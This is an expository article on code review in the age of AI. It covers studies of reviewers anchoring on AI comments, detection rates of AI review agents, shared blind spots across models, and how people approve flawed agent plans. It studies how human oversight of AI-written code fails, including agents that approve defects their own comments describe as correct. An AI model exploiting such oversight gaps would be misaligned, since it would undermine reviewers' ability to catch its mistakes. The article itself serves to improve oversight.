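A person who sees the AI's comments before reviewing a change is no longer reviewing it independently. If the tool withholds its comments until the person has submitted theirs, the two sets of comments stay independent, although someone who knows that an AI will check the code afterwards may read less carefully.

When the AI answers only on request, its effect on the reviewer's opinion depends on the question. A reviewer who asks what a function returns for an empty order still has to decide whether that result is right, but one who asks for a list of defects leaves most of the judgement to the AI. If an AI reviews alone, there is no human opinion to influence, and the concern is whether it overlooks the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

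In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) asked ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar to review two of its pull requests, one with an AI that supplied a summary and comments at the start and one with an AI that only answered questions. The developers generally preferred having the summary and comments at the start, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. But one worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else, and proposed looking for problems first and then asking the AI for more. The study didn't measure how many defects anyone found.

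Many reviewers no longer choose whether they or the AI review a change first. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), and 93 per cent had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Among those who described their own use of AI for reviewing, 46 per cent generated comments and chose which to post, while 23 per cent let the AI post its comments automatically.

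Organisations disagree on whether people should review code at all. Newman and colleagues mention a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, an open-source operating system, require human review of every change.

### Starting from an AI's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of showing reviewers the AI's comments first. The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The programs were small, from 75 to 528 lines of Java or Python, and included a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 issues in them, but only about 14 made a program behave incorrectly. The rest were problems such as duplicated code. Mäntylä and Lassenius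 had found roughly the same split in real reviews.

A third of the reviews began with no help. Another third began with a review by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, whose comments the developers could keep, edit or delete. For the remaining third, the researchers imitated a future AI reviewer that misses nothing. They wrote a review that named every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that a tool had produced it.

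| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42 per cent of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from those reviews found few others. They kept about 7 of the 9 issues ChatGPT reported and added fewer than 5 of their own, whereas developers without help reported nearly 8. Developers who had ChatGPT's reviews also tended to comment on the lines it had already marked. ChatGPT missed a serious defect in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

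Most of the issues ChatGPT added were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. Developers who had ChatGPT's reviews therefore found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The reviews didn't save time either, since developers had to read and check each comment. Those who had them took about 15 minutes longer on average, though chance could explain the difference.

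The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on detection. The best estimate is that ChatGPT's review did not change the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from half the odds to twice the odds. If people find 50 per cent of the issues without the review, they could find anywhere from 33 to 66 per cent with it.

GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the complete review may be a better guide to working with a good AI reviewer. Developers kept nearly all of the comments in that review, but every comment was correct, so we can't tell whether they would have rejected false ones.

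### CriticGPT

In OpenAI's study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the AI reviewer did better than the human reviewers. The researchers paid contractors to hide subtle defects in short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors reviewed the code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained to criticise answers. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

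Both models caught substantially more of the planted defects than the people did, even though the contractors who planted the defects were supposed to pick ones that an AI critic sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote fewer comments. Some people also didn't know the Python libraries involved.

People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people without help. They caught about as many defects as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false positives. In both studies, people who saw an AI's comments first had a detection rate fairly close to the AI's own. Seeing the comments didn't help when the AI found 42 per cent of the defects, but it did when the AI found more than people would have found alone. The people mainly contributed by removing false positives.

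### What review agents find now

Unlike CriticGPT, today's review agents can search the whole code base and run programs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a defect that somebody later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the defect before the change was merged, and in the other half it had got through. The agents weren't told that a defect existed. An agent got credit if one of its top five findings matched the defect. Three AI models judged the matches, and their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 40.

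| Model | Defects people caught in review | Defects people missed in review | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 48% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | 56% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% | $2.97 |

The best result rose from 48 to 72 per cent between February and July 2026, so the July figure may already be too low for the newest models. But it may overstate how many defects models find in a company's private code, because detection rates on 800 changes from two large industrial code bases were up to 25.5 percentage points lower than on open-source projects. About a fifth of that gap arose because only 23 per cent of the industrial defects were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 per cent in the open-source projects. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some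 of the open-source code, or discussions of it, in training.

Agents had trouble with many of the same things as people. They did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file and, like Dunsmore's students, on defects that depended on code elsewhere. They also did worse when the change was meant to fix a defect, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. The leading models opened the defective file in 96 per cent of runs but named the defect in only 56 per cent, so in most of the runs where they missed the defect, they had opened the right file.

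In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. This is a particular danger with AI-written changes, because the agent that made the mistake has usually written the comment and the description too.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82 per cent of the defects. They added the half that people had caught to the 64 per cent of the other half that the agent found, and didn't test people reviewing code with an agent's help. The 64 per cent is more useful because it estimates what an agent adds after a human review. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, but the benchmark counted only one known defect per change and didn't measure false positives.

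No published experiment seems to have repeated Tufano and colleagues' comparison with a reviewer this good. Developers' reports are encouraging. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78 per cent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent thought it had made them faster. But people who used AI for reviewing found it no easier, and if anything slightly harder, to keep up with the number of changes, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use AI. Yang and colleagues also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests in that study also took longer to close.

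### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer can't recognise a broken rule it doesn't know, unless the code itself contains evidence of the defect. In March 2026, Zietsman had Claude review five short functions containing textbook defects, five times each, without a specification. Claude found the defect every time. It then reviewed five functions that each broke a business-specific convention. It found three of those defects in every run and one in four of the five runs, and it never found the fifth.

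The insurance function with the fixed 365 days was among the three, probably because programmers recognize a hard-coded 365 as a warning sign. The defect Claude never found was in a function that estimates an interest rate between two known points. The function used a sensible general method instead of the one bond markets use. In all five runs, Claude raised an unrelated concern and approved the calculation.

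A third experiment used five more functions and four AI reviewers. The reviewers included OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, which used a Claude model that Amazon had adapted.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
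| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes respectively. Claude described the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs. Gemini's result shows that a model from another company can find a defect that Claude misses, but no model found the diagnosis defect in 20 attempts. Small clues also affected the results. After Zietsman removed an unused line that loaded a tool for date arithmetic, Amazon Q's score on the gas function fell from 5 of 5 to 2 of 5.

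These tests contain only 15 defects in all, and repeated runs on one function add little information, as with Kwon's files. Zietsman also chose the defects to test this idea. Because a person decided what to plant, the tests don't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. Testing that would require collecting defects that several models made unprompted and having each model review all of them. Still, a model that defends the wrong fuel rule when reviewing would presumably write it too.

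Using several models does not reliably solve the problem. Yang and colleagues compared a single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer with panels of three reviewers, whose findings another agent combined, and with a single reviewer asked for a more comprehensive list.

| Arrangement | Average detection rate | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 57% | $1.77 |
| Three reviewers, same model | 61% | $6.31 |
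| Three reviewers, different models | 60% | $6.24 |
| One reviewer, asked for a comprehensive list | 63% | $1.59 |

The mixed panel did no better than three copies of one model, and a different instruction did more than either panel for a quarter of the price. (The same instruction made hardly any difference to Claude Opus 5, which already wrote long lists.)

Giving the reviewer the missing rule is likely to help more. Zietsman had to rerun the second experiment because the descriptions in the functions stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. A team can deliberately provide the rules by giving the AI the specification and the original task, and by writing down rules that people know but haven't recorded. If a rule isn't written down, the reviewer has to be a person who knows it.

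### Choosing the order

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. This is the safest arrangement for important code, but people spend time reporting defects that the AI would have found anyway.

An alternative that takes less effort is for the author to run the AI reviewer and deal with its findings before anyone else sees the change. Newman and colleagues recommend this, as did some of the WirelessCar developers. The AI's comments can't influence the human reviewer as long as the tool hides them. Somebody should still check the fixes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that adopted suggestions from AI agents were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted suggestions from people.

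When human reviewers are left with only the defects the AI missed, the team should expect their detection rate to fall, even if they review as well as before. In Yang and colleagues' sample, people had caught 55 per cent of the defects that Claude Opus 5 found but only 36 per cent of those it missed.

Yang and colleagues would let an AI review a change alone only when the change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. For such changes, an AI reviewer is probably better than a person who approves them without reading.

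### Measuring what the AI adds

A team can measure what the AI adds by planting defects and having people review first. Suppose an online shop plants one defect in each of 40 changes. A person reviews each change and submits comments before seeing the AI's list.

| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person found it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Person missed it | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

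The AI finds 65 per cent of the defects, but only 11 that the person missed, which raises the detection rate from 50 per cent for the person alone to 78 per cent for both together. The best measure of what the AI adds is the share it finds of the defects the person missed, here 11 out of 20. With so few defects, the true share could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent.

The shop also has to count the time spent dismissing false positives. Suppose the AI made 120 comments, of which 26 concerned planted defects, 14 concerned real defects that were already in the code, and 80 were false positives. If the person had already reported 5 of the 14, the AI added 9 real defects. Dismissing 80 false positives at three minutes each takes four hours, or about 27 minutes for every real defect added. That time is well spent on code that handles payments, but not on an internal chart. Someone other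 than the reviewer should decide which comments are false.

An AI's finding helps only if somebody acts on it. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 3 of the 11 extra planted defects, the gain is 8. The team should also keep any comments the tool discards before showing its list. Kwon points out that discarding doubtful comments can make the remaining ones look more accurate without revealing how many of the discarded ones were right.

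A further test can show whether the AI's comments narrow people's attention. The organiser runs the AI on the planted defects in advance and selects the ones it misses. For a random half of these, reviewers see the AI's other comments before they start reviewing, and for the rest they see them afterwards. If people find 3 of 20 defects when they see the comments first and 7 of 20 when they review first, the difference could easily be luck. The same rates with 60 defects in each half would be good evidence that the comments make people miss defects.

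## Reviewing plans and designs before they are carried out

Many coding agents can write a plan for someone to approve before they start work. Defects are easy to fix at that point, but people are not good at spotting them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked people whether they trusted an AI agent's plans for everyday tasks. Those who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted 87 per cent of the sound ones and the same share of the flawed ones.

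### Why plans are hard to check

A reviewer who is unsure what a piece of code does can run it. A plan for moving a database is harder to test before it is carried out. A team can rehearse the move on a copy, but the copy won't have customers placing orders during the move.

Many defects in a plan are omissions, so there is no faulty line to notice. Most of the logic errors that Fagan reported from Aetna were omissions, and 14 of the 19 logic questions on his sample checklist for design inspections concern something missing.

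Leaving a step out of a plan can also stop an agent from doing something it would have done without the plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tested coding agents with different plans for fixing software problems. Two models more consistently began by reproducing the problem when they had no plan than when their plan left out only that step. Overall, agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, although with a shortened plan they did solve some problems they had failed to solve before.

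The standard for judging a plan is often unwritten too. A reviewer can compare code with its specification, but a plan may be based on only a one-line request. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that experienced developers also consider unstated requirements, such as security and performance. People may not even have decided what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people's idea of a correct result often changed while they watched an agent work.

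### Defects per page at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Inspectors at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory found far more defects per page in requirements than in code. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections from 1987 to 1990, including 39 of test plans and procedures. The densities below come from a curve fitted to the other 164.

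| Document | Inspections | Defects found per page |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requirements | 23 | 1.7 |
| Overall design | 15 | 0.9 |
| Detailed design | 92 | 0.5 |
| Code | 34 | 0.3 |

These are not detection rates. More than half of the inspected code was reused, so the comparison makes code look better than it would if programmers had written all of it from scratch. Unclear wording was one of the most common types of defect, and prose offers more opportunities for it than code does.

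The better argument for inspecting documents is that it saves time. Finding a defect in an inspection took 1.1 hours of staff time on average and fixing it took half an hour, with no reliable difference between types of document. Fixing a defect during testing took 5 to 17 hours on recent projects at the laboratory.

Kelly and colleagues also recommended teams of six to eight for requirements and overall designs, because larger teams had found more defects per page. But the teams of seven and eight mostly inspected requirements, which had the most defects per page anyway, so the extra people may have made no difference.

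### Experiments with requirements documents

Experiments can measure what share of defects reviewers find when the defects are already known. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, compared unguided reading, a checklist and scenarios in the experiment mentioned earlier, which had 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta (1998), in a paper with the same main title, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent.

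Each team of three inspected two documents, one on a water-level monitor (24 pages) and one on a car's cruise control (31 pages). McCarthy and colleagues used the same documents to study meetings. The researchers hadn't planted any of the known defects. Reviewers had up to two hours to read alone and another two to meet.

In the scenario teams, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. Their procedures broke general checklist questions into specific tasks, such as identifying the precision a requirement specified.

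| Average detection rate per team | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Teams using scenarios did best in every row, even though the researchers estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the defects the checklist covered. But each figure for the professionals is the average of just two teams, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. On the water-level monitor, one scenario team found 55 per cent of the defects and the other found 31 per cent. Teams that used scenarios for their first document also had to use them for the second, so a few able teams could have raised the scenario results on both.

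In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the experiment with the original researchers' materials but found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. They did confirm that meetings didn't raise the detection rate.

Giving reviewers separate procedures is therefore promising but unproven. Without guidance on how to read, three professionals working together missed about three quarters of the known defects, and three students typically missed more than half. A person approving a long plan alone would probably miss at least as large a share, although most agents' plans are much shorter than these documents and may be easier to check.

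### Active design reviews

The scenario method developed from an older proposal to make reviewers use a design instead of just reading it. In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985) described how the US Naval Research Laboratory reviewed new flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. They complained that reviewers in conventional design reviews had time to read very little of the mass of documents they received, and could avoid embarrassment in a large meeting by saying nothing.

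In an active design review, the designers write questions that reviewers can answer only by studying the design. One question was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" Parnas and Weiss avoided asking whether there was such an assumption, because a reviewer could say yes without looking. Some questions required reviewers to write a program that used the design.

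Reviewers answered different questions. An expert on an aircraft device checked whether the assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced the device with a similar one, while a programmer checked whether the assumptions gave enough information to use the device. A few people also reviewed the design as a whole to catch anything the designers' questions had missed. The designers then read the answers and discussed them with each reviewer, alone or in a small group.

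To help reviewers find omissions, the designers listed their assumptions separately, even when the rest of the design implied them. For example, the flight software had a function that reported whether the aircraft's system was in a particular mode. One listed assumption was that the system changed modes instantaneously. If the designers hadn't listed it, a reviewer comparing the list with the function should have asked what the function would report halfway through a change.

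Parnas and Weiss said they found many more defects this way than they would have in a conventional review, but gave no counts. In the mid-1990s, Porter and colleagues pointed out that supporters of such methods still hadn't shown by experiment that the methods worked better. They suggested that organisations might also be reluctant to give each reviewer a narrow task, because a defect outside those tasks might go unnoticed.

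### Questions for an agent's plan

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Copy every customer and order to the new database.
2. Check that both databases contain the same number of records.
3. Switch the website to the new database.
4. Run the automated tests on the website.
5. Delete the old database after seven days.

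The plan looks careful, and a reviewer who asks "Can we go back if something fails?" may answer yes, because the old database will exist for another week. The same reviewer would reach a different conclusion by answering three active questions.

| Question for the reviewer | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| The tests fail an hour after the switch. How would you return to the old database, and where would that hour's orders be? | There is no step for going back, and the new orders exist only in the new database. |
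| Which step copies an order placed between steps 2 and 3? | None. The order will be missing after the switch. |
| Which programs use the old database, and which step moves each one? | The plan covers only the website, but the accounts department also has an invoicing program that runs monthly. |

The first question shows that the plan has no rollback (a tested way to undo the change). Adding "switch back if the tests fail" would not be enough, because the shop would lose the latest orders. The team could record new orders in both databases until it is sure the move has worked, rehearse switching back, and decide in advance which failures would require switching back.

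To fix the second defect, the shop could stop taking orders from when the copying starts until after the switch. The third depends on knowledge that isn't in the plan, so the reviewer needs to ask someone in accounts. The shop should then move the invoicing program too, and keep the old database at least until that program has run successfully on the new one.

A check of the plan's headings would miss all three defects. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often covered the steps, the files involved and the tests, and suggested that a plan lacking any of these probably isn't detailed enough. This plan lacks a list of files, but the agent could add one and pass that check without fixing the defects.

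### How often people trust flawed plans

He and colleagues analysed results from 248 people who worked online through six tasks with an agent in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date. Three of its plans were flawed. 127 of the participants couldn't change the plans, and the table shows how many of them said they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The last column covers the 63 who also couldn't intervene while the agent carried out the plan.

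| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The trust figures combine the published averages for two groups. Participants answered a question about trust and had no button to reject a plan, so the figures are only the closest available substitute for an approval rate.

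The currency plan is the clearest failure. It put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, though it would be easy to forget. Trusting the credit card plan was more reasonable, since the plan usually worked despite its flaw. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even judging a plan correctly doesn't guarantee the result.

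Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of another 121 participants who could edit them, 104 changed at least one plan. Correct results on the currency task rose from none to about 12 per cent, but on the alarm task they fell from 92 to 79 per cent because some people damaged a sound plan. One participant, who found planning difficult, wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

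People with more at stake might have read more carefully. The money in these tasks was imaginary, and the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was five pence. Current agents also write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so reviewers have fewer flawed plans to catch but may be less alert to them.

A smaller study used a more recent agent, Magentic-UI, which lets people edit its plan before it starts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 technology company employees three tasks to run at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing the price of aquarium passes. The employees and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. Some mistakes arose while the agent was carrying out the plan, so this result doesn't measure how often plan review fails.

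In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people different summaries of an agent's finished work. People found the most errors with a summary of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. A plan also describes a process, so it may reassure reviewers in the same way.

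The researchers then built an interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. It still suggests that displaying assumptions is not enough, whereas Parnas and Weiss required reviewers to do something with them.

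### Approving a plan and testing the approval

The reviewer should spend a few minutes listing what the plan needs before reading the agent's version. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A list for the database move might include "orders during the move", "a way to undo the move" and "other programs", which would make all three omissions easier to notice.

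The reviewer can then answer two or three active questions in writing, mainly about steps that are hard to undo. Someone who knows the business should choose at least one of the questions, because if the agent writes them all, it may leave out the same things it left out of the plan. The agent shouldn't answer the questions for the reviewer, because a plausible answer is easy to accept without checking the plan.

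Some developers also ask other AI models to look for gaps. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who has a second model review the plan for any difficult feature and says this often improves the plan greatly. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who build a plan with several agents and treat disagreements between them as signs of weak assumptions. These are developers' own accounts and don't measure how many defects the extra models found. Agreement between agents is weak evidence that a plan is complete, because they may all lack information about the invoicing program.

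No published experiment seems to have measured what share of defects people find in a coding agent's plans before approving them, or whether active questions raise that share. Recent experiments, such as the one by Dissanayake and colleagues, test how people oversee an agent's finished work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* describes it as an open question whether plan files improve the resulting software at all.

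A team can test its own plan reviews with 20 sound plans from past projects. The organiser removes a necessary step from 10 of them, chosen at random, and gives all 20 to a reviewer who hasn't seen them before. The reviewer either approves each plan or names what is missing. A reviewer who rejects 3 of the 10 flawed plans and 3 of the 10 sound ones may just be guessing, so those rejections alone don't establish a detection rate of 30 per cent. The organiser should count a defect as found only if the reviewer names the missing step, and should report rejected sound plans as false positives.
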